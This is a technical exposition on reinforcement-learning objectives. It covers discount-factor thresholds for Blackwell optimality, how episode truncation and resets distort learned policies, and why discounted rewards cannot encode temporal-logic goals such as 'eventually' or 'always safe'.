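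Policies can also tie on bias. Dewanto and Gallagher give a three-state example in which two routes each collect 2 points in total and then end in a state that gives no reward. Both routes have an average of 0 and a bias of 2, but one collects its points sooner, so it has a higher value at every discount factor between 0 and 1 and is the only Blackwell optimal route. To break such ties, Arthur Veinott in 1969 split the remainder into further terms, each smaller than the last as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and compared policies on one term after another. In an MDP with $n$ states, the first $n$ terms (counting gain and bias) are always enough to reach Blackwell optimality.

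For a server that has to run indefinitely, average reward is too weak a criterion, because a policy can cause a year of avoidable outages at the start and still have the best average. Comparing bias as well rules that policy out. The stricter criteria only separate policies whose gains and losses have the same total but different timing, which doesn't matter to an owner who cares equally about today and the tenth year. Blackwell optimality is therefore somewhat more than such an owner needs. This matters because the strictest few criteria can be very hard to meet.

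### A slow transition defeats any fixed discount factor

Blackwell's theorem guarantees that each MDP has a discount factor close enough to 1, but not that one discount factor is close enough for all MDPs. An example with three states shows the difference. The server is running its old set-up, migrating, or running its new set-up. In the old set-up, the agent can leave the server alone and earn 1 point per step (option A) or start migrating (option B). During the migration the agent earns nothing, and each step has a probability $p$ of finishing it. The new set-up then pays 2 points per step forever. The only difference from the earlier migration is that the delay is random.

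Let $V_B$ be the value of migrating. One step from now, the agent either has the new set-up, worth $2/(1-\gamma)$, or is still migrating, so

$$V_B=\gamma\Big[p\cdot\frac{2}{1-\gamma}+(1-p)V_B\Big],\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V_B=\frac{2\gamma p}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma p)}.$$

Option A is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. B is worth more when $2\gamma p>1-\gamma+\gamma p$, that is, when

$$\gamma>\frac{1}{1+p}.$$

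The effective horizon at the crossover is $1+1/p$, and the average length of the migration is $1/p$, so the agent has to look about as far ahead as the migration takes.

| Chance of completion per step | Average migration | Blackwell threshold | Effective horizon at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.990099 | 101 steps |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 0.999001 | 1,001 steps |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps | 0.999999 | 1,000,001 steps |

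For every $p$ above zero, B has a long-run average reward of 2 and A has 1. But for any discount factor we fix in advance, a small enough $p$ makes A the discounted optimum. At $\gamma=0.99$, this happens when migration takes more than 99 steps on average. The agent then gives up half of the attainable long-run reward, and the loss is the same whether $\gamma$ is far below the threshold or just below it. At $p=0$, B never gives any reward, so the right choice depends on whether $p$ is exactly zero or only very small.

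### Bounds on the threshold

If the MDP is known, its size and the fineness of its numbers put a ceiling on the threshold. Let $n$ be the number of states. Suppose the rewards are whole numbers between $-W$ and $W$, and all transition probabilities are fractions with the common denominator $M$. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived the first general ceiling designed for this purpose. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, lowered it, and Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, lowered it again. The newest version is the simplest to write down. Blackwell optimality is guaranteed once the effective horizon exceeds

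$$1+4WM^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor}.$$

The last factor is a binomial coefficient, which roughly doubles with each extra state. For the migration with $p=0.01$, we have $n=3$, $W=2$ and $M=100$. The three formulas then give very different answers:

| Source of the guarantee | Effective horizon that is certain to be enough |
|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | about $10^{88}$ steps |
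| Gaubert and colleagues | about $2\times10^{13}$ steps |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | about 480,000 steps |
| Exact threshold | 101 steps |

The improvement is very large, but the best upper bound is still almost 5,000 times too high for this example. A general bound can't be much lower, because some MDPs require a horizon of order $M^{n-1}$.

Allamigeon and colleagues construct an example that can be described with coin tosses. The agent can stay at the start for 0 points, or lose 1 point to toss a coin. Heads moves it to the next state, where it tosses again at no loss, and tails sends it back to the start. After $n-1$ heads in a row, it reaches a state that gives 1 point per step forever. The best long-run policy is to keep trying, because the agent eventually succeeds and then averages 1 point per step instead of 0. But success takes about $2^{n-1}$ attempts on average, each starting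 with the loss of a point. The final reward outweighs those losses only if the agent counts slightly more than $2^{n-1}$ steps of it.

With 31 states, the required horizon is over a billion steps, or about 2,000 years at one decision a minute. Each additional state doubles it. Realistic models have far more than 31 states. Recording which of the 13 machines in Foley and Highnam's network are compromised takes $2^{13}=8{,}192$ states. With $M=2$ and $W=1$, the guaranteed horizon for a model of that size is a number with more than 4,900 digits, too large to help anyone choose a setting.

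A bound like this covers the worst MDP of a given size, and an ordinary MDP may have a much lower critical discount factor. In Dewanto and Gallagher's experiments on a small grid-navigation task, the critical discount factor was about 0.83, an effective horizon of six steps. Even within one family of tasks, it varied in no simple way with the number of states and the size of a reward. So a discount factor that worked on one version of a task is weak evidence that it will work on the next.

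### When every transition is certain

The coin-tossing example relies on chance. If every action has only one possible outcome, then $M=1$, so the factor $M^{n-1}$ equals 1, and the average-reward threshold then differs from the Blackwell threshold. The table gives the effective horizons from Allamigeon and colleagues' results. Here $c$ is a positive constant that may differ between entries, and $W$ is held fixed in the last column.

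| Transitions | To guarantee the best average | To guarantee the best bias | To guarantee Blackwell optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | at most of order $Wn^3$ | at most of order $Wn^4$ | at most $e^{c\sqrt n\log n}$, and at least $e^{c(n\log n)^{1/3}}$ in some MDPs |
| Random | at least $M^{n-1}$ in some MDPs | at least $M^{n-1}$ in some MDPs | at least $M^{n-1}$ in some MDPs |

For 100 states, deterministic transitions and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the exact formula for the average gives about 667,000 steps, which at one decision a minute is 15 months, long but not absurd. For the bias, the figure is about 16 million steps. For Blackwell optimality, the number of steps has no such polynomial limit, though it still grows more slowly than exponentially.

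In the hard deterministic cases, the agent can either stay put for zero reward or repeat a loop with rewards $c_0,c_1,\dots,c_m$, which is worth $(c_0+c_1\gamma+\dots+c_m\gamma^m)/(1-\gamma^{m+1})$. The Blackwell threshold is the numerator's largest root below 1, so the question is how close to 1 that root can be. But past the average and bias thresholds, the only policies whose ranking can still change have the same average and the same bias. They differ only in the timing of rewards with equal totals, which an owner with no preference for early rewards can ignore.

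With random transitions, aiming only for the best average reward doesn't help in this way. In the coin-tossing example, an agent whose discount factor is below the threshold never tosses, so its average reward is 0 instead of 1.

There are two other ways to soften the worst case. One is to accept a policy whose average reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best. Gaubert and colleagues cite a result for MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other. If rewards are scaled to a fixed range, an effective horizon of order $H/\epsilon$ is enough, where $H$ is the longest expected travel time between any two states when the agent takes the fastest route. This removes the explicit dependence on the number of states, but $H$ itself can be exponentially large, and using the bound still requires knowing it. The other way is to study slightly randomised problems instead of the worst ones.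 *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) does this for deterministic games and obtains polynomial running times. That is encouraging for planning with a known deterministic model, but it does not cover problems with random transitions.

### Why the bounds need fractions of known size

The slow migration example shows that no upper bound below 1 on the threshold can depend only on the number of states. The example has three states for every $p$, but its threshold can be as close to 1 as we like. Small differences in reward can also push the threshold toward 1. If one option gives 1 point per step and another gives $1+\delta$ points per step after a one-step delay, the second has the higher discounted return only when $\gamma>1/(1+\delta)$, which approaches 1 as $\delta$ shrinks.

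The sizes of the numbers enter the proof through the coefficients of polynomials. Allamigeon and colleagues replace the discount factor with the interest rate $\rho=(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is near zero when $\gamma$ is near 1. They show that comparing policies that differ in a single state is enough. Each comparison depends on the sign of a polynomial in $\rho$, which can be written with whole-number coefficients because the rewards are whole numbers and the probabilities are fractions. For the migration with $p=0.01$, one such polynomial is $1-100\rho$, which is zero at $\rho=0.01$.

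We can assume the constant term of such a polynomial isn't zero, because if it is, we can divide by $\rho$ until it isn't. The constant term is a whole number, so its absolute value is at least 1. When $\rho$ is small enough, the other terms add up to less than 1 in absolute value and cannot cancel it, so the polynomial has no root that close to zero and the policies cannot swap places there. How small $\rho$ must be depends on the largest coefficient, and hence on $W$, $M$ and $n$. If the data could be arbitrary real numbers, the constant term could be arbitrarily close to zero, and the argument would not give a threshold that depends only on $W$, $M$ and $n$.

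Allamigeon and colleagues note that a common denominator arises naturally when someone estimates the probabilities as frequencies in past data. But the ceiling then applies to the estimated model. If a migration has one chance in 5,000 of completing at each step and the records cover 1,000 steps, they will most likely contain no completion. In that case the estimated probability is zero, and the best policy in the estimated model is never to migrate. Identifying a Blackwell-optimal policy from data is harder than computing one from a known model.

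### The cost of a longer horizon

Even when the threshold is known, training with a discount factor above it may take too much computation or data. Strategy iteration, which repeatedly improves a policy for a known model, is guaranteed to finish within a number of rounds roughly proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$. For some methods that learn an unknown environment from samples, the bound grows with the cube of that quantity. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore multiplies the first bound by about ten and the second by about a thousand. The bounds grow because each round of updates carries information about a reward back by only a step or so, and a higher discount factor makes more distant rewards matter.

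Exact planning can avoid some of this difficulty. An MDP with one agent and known probabilities can be written as a linear program, a standard optimisation problem, and Grand-Clément and Petrik note that the time to solve it depends on how many digits $\gamma$ has. The number $1-2^{-30}$ has an effective horizon of about a billion steps but takes only 30 binary digits to write. Their upper bound, though very close to 1, therefore still gives a polynomial-time method for finding Blackwell-optimal policies. An agent that learns by trial and error can't avoid the difficulty this way, because it has to experience the slow events.

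### What "just raise gamma" achieves

In a finite world, raising the discount factor far enough removes the conflict between the discounted objective and the long-run average. If an engineer knows that the slowest process that matters takes about 1,000 steps, the migration example suggests using a horizon well beyond 1,000 steps. At ten times the average migration time, B is worth about 1.8 times as much as A, so even a fairly inaccurate learner should detect the difference. At the threshold, A and B are worth the same, and a small error can lead the learner to choose either one.

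Without that knowledge, trying several discount factors can't confirm that one of them is high enough. When $p$ is one in a million, the same policy comes out best at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999 and 0.99999, and it is the wrong one. A trainer who saw the same result five times would reasonably conclude that a higher discount factor wouldn't change the ranking.

A discount factor above the threshold also does not ensure that the agent learns the right policy, because the threshold applies only to exactly optimal policies. In the earlier example of the two update tools, the threshold is zero, yet a learner that accepts slightly suboptimal policies may still pick the faulty tool.

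Numerical precision also limits how close to 1 the discount factor can be in practice. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that with finite-precision arithmetic, a discount factor very close to 1 can blur the finer distinctions that Blackwell optimality depends on. The 32-bit floating-point numbers common in neural networks cannot represent every whole number above about 17 million. If the average reward is 1 and the effective horizon is longer than 17 million steps, a one-point difference between two values can be lost to rounding. Subtracting the average reward first, as Naik and colleagues do, helps with the rounding but not with the slow learning.

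The discount factor only weights rewards that occur during the training run. If rewards after step 500 don't count, then at any discount factor, a migration that takes 1,000 steps is scored on the reward it loses along the way and not on the reward it brings once finished.

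## What happens when an ongoing task is cut into episodes

A migration that outlasts the training run counts as a pure loss only if training assigns no value to what happens after the last step. That is correct when the run ends in termination, meaning that the task itself is over, as when a robot falls and can't get up. It is wrong when the run is truncated, meaning that only the recording stops. Foley and Highnam's simulator reset the network after 100 steps, but a real network would have kept running. Software that handles a truncation like a termination trains the agent as if the ongoing task ended at the last recorded step.

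### Fixed and random lengths

A run can have a fixed length or a random one. Suppose chance decides the length $H$, whatever the agent does. The reward at step $h$ counts only if the run gets that far, so the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big]=\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}\Pr(H\ge h)\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_h].$$

Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, use this identity to treat any distribution of episode lengths as a form of discounting. Ordinary discounting is the case in which every step has the same probability, $1-\gamma$, of being the last, so the episode reaches step $h$ with probability $\gamma^{h-1}$.

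A fixed episode length gives full weight to every step up to the limit and none to later steps. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a discount factor that drops to zero at the cut. In the earlier migration example, migrating earns nothing for $k$ steps and then 2 points per step, while staying earns 1 point per step. In a run of $H$ steps, staying earns $H$ points and migrating at the start earns $2(H-k)$, so migrating is better only if $H>2k$. The 69-step migration therefore needs a run of at least 139 steps, and in 100-step episodes staying earns more even without discounting.

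The effect of cutting an ongoing task into episodes depends on more than the average length of a run. Under all three rules below, runs average 100 steps and rewards are summed without discounting.

| How long runs last | Longest migration worth making | When to start it |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100 steps | 49 steps | Step 1 (step 3 is too late) |
| Each step has a 1 per cent chance of being the last | 68 steps | At the first opportunity, whenever it comes |
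| Nine in ten last 10 steps, one in ten lasts 910 | 449 steps | After step 10 |

If the chance of stopping is constant, the agent can always expect another 100 steps, so the best policy doesn't depend on the time. Under the last rule, a run that gets past step 10 is certain to last another 900 steps, so the best policy collects its points for ten steps before starting a long migration. Mandal and colleagues also point out that if the weights don't shrink by a constant factor, the best policy may depend on the time.

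### Near a known end

A fixed end also discourages upkeep. Suppose an agent loses 0.2 points each time it clears a server's old log files, and loses 1 point 30 steps after each time it skips this. In an ongoing task, it should clear the files at every step. In an episode, the losses from skipping during the last 30 steps fall after the cut, so the best policy stops clearing 30 steps before the end. The agent avoids losing 6 points but leaves 30 points of damage. Lengthening the episode from 100 to 5,000 steps shrinks the neglected share from 30 per cent to 0.6 per cent, but the agent still neglects the last 30 steps.

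*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) gives a starker example, the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in a safe state, where waiting earns nothing. It can jump, which earns 1 point but lands it in a trap where it loses 1 point at every later step. In an episode of fixed length, the best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. In the ongoing task at $\gamma=0.99$, jumping is worth $1-99=-98$, so the best policy is never to jump.

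These policies need a clock because the value of being in a state depends on how much time is left. Let $V_n(s)$ be the best total obtainable from state $s$ with $n$ steps to go, and $V_0=0$. Then

$$V_n(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{n-1}(s')\Big].$$

The rewards and probabilities are the same in every round, but $V_{n-1}$ depends on the number of steps left. With one step left, for example, only the immediate reward matters. The best policy may therefore need a separate rule for each number of steps left. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that adding the time to the state turns a fixed-length task into an ordinary one that ends when it reaches a terminal state.

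The clock also makes exact planning harder in the worst case. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no polynomial-time method solves fixed-horizon planning, although such methods exist for discounted and average rewards. The equation above takes one round per step, so it is easy to apply for 500 steps, but a horizon written with seven more digits needs at least a billion rounds.

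Learning gets harder if the environment can behave differently at different steps of an episode. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the number of samples needed then grows with the fourth power of the episode length, compared with the cube of the effective horizon in the discounted case.

### When the early part of a long run is right anyway

A fixed end does not necessarily distort the whole run. Shapiro (1968), in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, proved that in a finite discounted MDP, if enough steps remain, the best immediate decision is also a best decision for the unlimited task. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) describes the same pattern in undiscounted, deterministic planning problems, where the best path approaches a steady optimum, stays near it for most of the run and leaves it only in the final periods.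 The term "turnpike" refers to a motorway, which a driver on a long journey leaves only near the destination.

*Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) gives a short proof for the discounted case. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest loss in the unlimited task from one wrong action followed by perfect play. As $n$ grows, the best discounted value with $n$ steps left approaches the unlimited value. Once the two differ by less than $\Delta/2$ in every state, a wrong action can't rank above a right one. If that holds whenever at least $K$ steps would remain after the current one, then in a run of $T$ steps the first $T-K$ decisions are right for the unlimited task. Only the last $K$ decisions can depend on how many steps are left. The smallest such $K$ is called the turnpike integer.

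How long the end effect lasts depends on how close the decision is. For the migration, we can work out how many steps must remain for starting it to be the best choice:

| Length of the migration | Steps that must remain, no discounting | Steps that must remain, $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 21 | 22 |
| 50 steps | 101 | 156 |
| 68 steps | 137 | 461 |
| 69 steps | 139 | never worthwhile |

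At $\gamma=0.99$, the 68-step migration is barely better than staying, so $\Delta$ is tiny and the end effect is long. In a 500-step episode, the agent should start this migration only during the first 40 steps. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* proves that the turnpike integer is finite for any one discount factor but, in almost every finite MDP, grows without limit near certain discount factors. For example, the 69-step migration is worth starting only with at least 504 steps left at $\gamma=0.9901$, and 787 at $\gamma=0.99001$. Feinberg and He (2025), in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, suggest shifting the discount factor slightly when planning converges slowly. This can shorten the computation, but it also slightly changes the objective.

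An owner who cares about the long-run average reward needs a result without discounting. Piunovskiy proves one, provided that the value of one more step becomes the same from every starting state as the run gets longer. The early decisions in a long enough run then belong to policies with the best average reward. For the migration with a random completion time, the run must be about 1.6 times as long as the average migration. If that average is a million steps, an episode would need about 1.6 million steps, which is impractical.

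The condition can fail when good behaviour runs in a cycle. In Piunovskiy's counterexample, a budget takes the place of the clock. A steady action always spends 2 units and earns 2 points. A risky action earns slightly more but occasionally spends 3 units, so it earns less per unit. If the budget is even, the steady action is best. If it is odd, the risky action is best, because spending 3 units once makes the budget even and avoids wasting a unit at the end. This is true however large the budget is, so the end can affect decisions arbitrarily far ahead of it.

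### Two ways to handle the cut

The value assigned to the final state matters a great deal in a short run, though it has little effect at the start of a very long one. If that value were correct for the unlimited task, even a one-step plan would choose the right action. One of Pardo and colleagues' two remedies relies on this.

Many algorithms learn the value $v(s)$ of a state by moving their estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the current estimate for the next state. This is called bootstrapping. When an episode terminates, the target is the reward alone, because nothing follows. If the software handles a time limit in the same way, an agent without a clock gets contradictory targets for the same state.

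Suppose a server sits in a single state and earns 1 point per step. At $\gamma=0.99$, the state's true value is 100. In 100-step episodes, the learning target for the value estimate $v$ is $1+0.99v$ on 99 steps and 1 on the last, an average of $1+0.9801v$, so the estimate settles at about 50. The agent has in effect learned with a discount factor of 0.9801, and the time limit has halved its effective horizon. In a larger task, the distortion varies from state to state because the agent's behaviour affects which states it is in when the limit is reached.

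If the task really does end at step $T$, Pardo and colleagues give the agent the remaining time $T-t$ as an input. The estimate becomes $v(s,T-t)$, and the target is

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{at every ending, including the time limit,}\\ r+\gamma\,v(s',\,T-t-1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The targets no longer conflict, because the agent can distinguish a state with 50 steps left from the same state with one step left. It can then learn the best policy for a task that ends, and that policy includes the neglect and the last-minute jump.

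If the task is ongoing, the time limit should not affect the values at all. The target is then

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended,}\\ r+\gamma\,v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit.}\end{cases}$$

The simulator still resets after step $T$, but the last update includes the estimated value of the state where the run stopped. The algorithm does not treat the reset as part of the task. Pardo and colleagues call this method partial-episode bootstrapping.

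Three agents were trained on a grid with a prize of 50 points in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move lost the agent 1 point, staying put lost it nothing, and an episode lasted at most three steps from a random cell. The agent with a clock went for the nearest prize if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed put, which is the best policy for three steps. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always headed for the 50 points, which is the best policy without a limit, and it learned the longer routes by combining three-step runs. The standard agent always went for the nearest prize, even when it was out of reach, so its policy was not the best one with or without the limit.

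The same difference appeared in simulated robots trained with PPO. On Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, the agent with a clock learned to dive just before the 300-step limit to gain some distance, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. With partial-episode bootstrapping, a hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep going for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. The method also clearly beat standard PPO in tests of up to a million steps on Hopper and a two-legged walker, both trained with 300-step episodes. But those test scores were discounted, apparently at the training value of 0.99, which leaves almost no weight on anything after the first thousand steps. They are therefore weaker evidence of endurance than the hopper that kept going for two hours.

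Partial-episode bootstrapping removes the effect of the cut but keeps the discount, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the best policy still does not carry out a 69-step migration. The method also needs an accurate estimate of value beyond the cut. If a disk takes 5,000 steps to fill up, but every run starts with it empty and stops after 100, the training data contains no examples of what happens when the disk is full. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states for this kind of reason. Here, some runs would have to start with a nearly full disk.

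Another option is to keep running the simulator past the limit. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* when they first train a value estimate. They calculate how many extra steps keep the omitted discounted reward below a chosen tolerance. For rewards of at most 1 point per step and a tolerance of 1 point, the formula gives 459 extra steps at $\gamma=0.99$ and about 6,900 at $\gamma=0.999$.

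### Resets as help and resets as a different goal

Resets also move the agent to places it might not reach by itself, which can help it learn even when the goal stays the same. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, from January 2025, compared training without resets to training with a small chance of a reset at every step, using five simulated robots that could get from almost any position to any other. With soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages varied actions, resets raised the final reward per step, after subtracting the reward from random actions, by 1,384 per cent for a swimming robot and by 201 per cent for a humanoid learning to stand up. Resets changed SAC's result by less than 6 per cent on two robot-arm tasks.

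With another algorithm, the humanoid stayed in a small set of poor positions for long periods without resets, which suggests one reason they help. The swimmer's problem was different. One of its angles had no upper or lower limit, and in one run without resets it drifted to −50 radians, about eight full turns, so the network kept receiving unfamiliar numbers. Recording the same angle as a number between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ improved SAC's performance by 1,027 per cent without resets. The rules governing the robot's movement and rewards stayed the same, so for the swimmer, resets had mostly made up for a poor choice of input.

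In five other tasks, where the simulator reset the robot when it flipped over or was about to fall, the study compared two training goals. The episodic goal counted rewards only up to the reset, while the continuing goal subtracted 10 points for the reset and also counted later rewards. Over 10,000 test steps, a humanoid trained with SAC on the continuing goal earned 8.01 points per step and needed about 164 resets. The episodic version earned 6.16 points per step and needed between one and two resets. The continuing agent did better on the stated goal because it gained more points by moving aggressively than it lost to resets.

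Whether that is good behaviour depends on whether a fall is really only as bad as losing 10 points. With a 1-point penalty, the same humanoid needed 215 resets; with a 100-point penalty, it needed about two. Its reward per step before penalties was almost identical, at 7.64 and 7.61 respectively, so the extra falls brought essentially no benefit. Results for other robots and algorithms were less consistent, and in a few cases the robot fell more often under the higher penalty.

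Adding a constant to every reward in a continuing task raises the average of every policy equally. In an episodic task where a fall ends the episode, it favours policies that stay up longer. Reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward, is therefore safe in continuing tasks but not in episodic ones. Across the study's 15 robot tasks, it improved SAC by an average of 158 per cent, but the swimmer alone gained 2,273 per cent, and the other fourteen gained about 7 per cent on average. Centering also didn't replace resets as an aid to exploration, since it brought no gain on the stand-up task, where resets had helped SAC a lot.

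In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) separate ending an episode from returning the robot to its starting position. They first kept the resets but removed the endings, so that a fall on the Hopper task became an ordinary step leading back to a standing position. Because resets were now part of the goal, the robot learned to dive forward, fall, be reset and dive again. In most runs this yielded more reward per step than the usual episodic training, but the total between resets stayed below 1,000 points, roughly what a robot gets by standing still for a full episode. Penalizing each fall by 500 points and removing a constant bonus restored proper hopping.

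The next experiment removed time-based resets from a task in which a robot arm earns 100 points each time it reaches a target. In the version with resets, the arm returned to its starting position every 50 steps while the target stayed where it was, so the aim was the same in both versions. Without resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly. The arm often stood still or got stuck at the limit of its base joint, and it visited a much narrower range of positions. Two changes to the algorithm each recovered the lost performance without resets. One was layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the value network on a similar scale, and the other made actions more random whenever the average reward stopped improving.

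On a real robot arm that had to keep a ball on a screen from falling, only the added randomness worked. With layer normalisation alone, the arm repeatedly triggered emergency stops, and combining the two also failed. Farrahi and Mahmood report one run per method on this task, so the ranking of the methods on real hardware is uncertain.

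## Whether rewards can express always, eventually and infinitely often

All the goals so far have been totals or averages of points, but other ongoing goals are conditions that a run either meets or fails. The owner of a server may want customer data never to leak, and may have no sensible way to decide how many hours of uptime would make up for a leak. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such conditions on infinite runs. Its formulas are built from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the data is safe". These are combined using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time, including "always" ($\Box$) and "eventually" ($\Diamond$).

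| Goal | Formula | What a finite run can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The data is always safe | $\Box\,\text{safe}$ | Failure only |
| The agent eventually recovers some lost files | $\Diamond\,\text{recovered}$ | Success only |
| Backups happen infinitely often | $\Box\Diamond\,\text{backup}$ | Neither |
| The server is eventually always stable | $\Diamond\Box\,\text{stable}$ | Neither |

The third formula means that at every step, another backup is still to come. The fourth allows any finite number of crashes, but not infinitely many.

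A policy's value under such a goal is the probability that its run satisfies the formula. A run with one leak therefore counts the same as a run with a hundred, and it doesn't matter when the leaks happen.

### Automata and products

Finite automata define the omega-regular goals, a somewhat larger class than LTL goals. An automaton reads the run step by step and moves between a finite number of its own states. For "backups happen infinitely often", two states are enough, one for steps with a backup and one for steps without. The automaton accepts the run if it visits the backup state infinitely often. This is an example of a Büchi condition, which requires visiting certain good states infinitely often. A Rabin condition is a list of pairs, each with a "red" and a "green" set of states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the red set only finitely often and the green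 set infinitely often.

Running the automaton alongside the MDP gives a larger MDP called the product. Each state of the product pairs a server state with an automaton state, so ten server states and two automaton states give 20 pairs. A policy that depends only on the current pair has all the memory the automaton supplies.

### What counts as a translation

If we already know the best policy, it is easy to write a reward for it, but then we don't need to train an agent to find it. Skalse and Abate note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any policy that takes one fixed action in each state, there is a reward on states and actions that makes it optimal. A reward of 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for all others is enough.

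*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines an optimality-preserving translation as a computable rule that turns a goal into a reward objective. The rule may use the states, the actions, the starting state and the labels, which list the propositions that hold in each state. It may not use the transition probabilities, because a useful translation has to work before they are known. Yet for every possible set of probabilities, each policy that is optimal for the rewards must also be optimal for the goal.

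The rewards may come from a reward machine, a reward function with a finite memory. The machine updates its own state after every step, and the reward depends on the machine's current state and on what just happened in the MDP.

### Why discounted rewards cannot express "eventually"

Suppose a server has lost some files and the goal is to recover them eventually. A repair tool recovers them at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise destroys them for good. A repeated search does no harm and finds them with probability 0.001 at each step, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. The search is therefore the better policy for this goal.

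The obvious reward is 1 point on recovery. As Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, explain, a discounted objective then gives $\gamma^k$ to a run that first reaches the goal at step $k$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the tool is worth $0.99\times0.9=0.891$. The value $V$ of the search satisfies

$$V=0.99\,\big[0.001+0.999\,V\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{0.00099}{0.01099}\approx0.090.$$

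Under the discounted objective, the tool is worth almost ten times as much. Even a tool that worked only one time in ten would rank higher, with a value of 0.099. An agent that is optimal for these rewards could therefore give up certain success and accept a 90 per cent chance of failure, so the encoding also fails the lenient test of expression.

A high enough discount factor corrects the ranking in any one case. If the tool works with probability $q$ and the search succeeds with probability $p$ per step, the search is worth more once the effective horizon exceeds $q(1-p)/(p(1-q))$. An undiscounted episode also works if it is long enough. With $p=0.001$, the requirements are as follows:

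| Probability that the tool works | Effective horizon needed | Episode length needed without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8,991 steps | 2,302 steps |
| 0.99 | 98,901 steps | 4,603 steps |
| 0.999 | 998,001 steps | 6,905 steps |

The search takes 1,000 steps on average in every row. The horizon has to be much longer than that because the discount acts like a constant risk of stopping, which can cut off the search early. A fixed episode length guarantees the search a certain number of attempts, so the required length grows more slowly. Both the required horizon and the required episode length still grow without limit as $q$ approaches 1 or $p$ approaches 0.

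Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward machine works for all transition probabilities, so a cleverer reward, such as a small bonus for every step of searching, can't work for all of them either. Their proof uses a choice like the one between the tool and the search.

Suppose some reward machine and discount factor worked for all probabilities. We can rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking. First consider a world where the tool always works and the search never does. Let $G_{\text{tool}}$ be the discounted reward of a run in which the tool succeeds and the files stay recovered, and $G_{\text{search}}$ that of a run that searches forever. Only the tool achieves the goal in this world, so $G_{\text{tool}}\ge G_{\text{search}}+\varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon>0$.

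Because of the discount, there is a step $t$ after which all later rewards together are worth at most $\varepsilon/2$. Now change the world slightly. Let the tool fail so rarely that its expected reward falls by at most $\varepsilon/4$. Let the search succeed eventually, but with such a small probability per step that it almost certainly lasts beyond step $t$, so that the chance of an earlier success adds at most $\varepsilon/8$ to its value. The rewards attached to any particular run are the same in both worlds, because they depend on what happened and not on how likely it was. Therefore

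$$J(\text{tool})\;\ge\;G_{\text{search}}+\tfrac34\varepsilon\;>\;G_{\text{search}}+\tfrac58\varepsilon\;\ge\;J(\text{search}),$$

where $J$ is the expected discounted reward. The rewards still favour the tool, but the search now succeeds with probability 1 and the tool does not.

The proof doesn't rely on the machine's memory being finite, so it also rules out discounted rewards that depend on the whole history. Recovered files stay recovered in this example, so "eventually recovered", "infinitely often recovered" and "eventually always recovered" all have the same probability, and the argument covers all three.

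Alur and colleagues add that the proof is easy to adapt to "always safe". For example, suppose installing a new firewall carries a one-off 10 per cent risk of a leak and no risk afterwards, while the old firewall has a 0.001 probability of leaking at each step. With a penalty of 1 point for the first leak and $\gamma=0.99$, the new firewall loses 0.099 points on average and the old one loses 0.090. Discounted training therefore favours keeping the old firewall, even though it is certain to leak eventually.

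### Choosing the discount factor afterwards

The theorem says that if the designer fixes the rewards and the discount factor without knowing the transition probabilities, they will fail in some world. A designer who knows the probabilities can pick a discount factor high enough for that world, as with the slow migration. Alur and colleagues review several published methods of this kind. Each has an adjustable parameter and a proof that some value is high enough, but that value depends on the transition probabilities.

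One such method handles Büchi conditions by adding an artificial exit to the product. After each visit to a good state, the agent leaves through the exit with probability $1-\lambda$, and leaving counts as success. An agent that would otherwise visit good states infinitely often is certain to leave eventually, but one that would make a large, finite number of visits will probably leave too.

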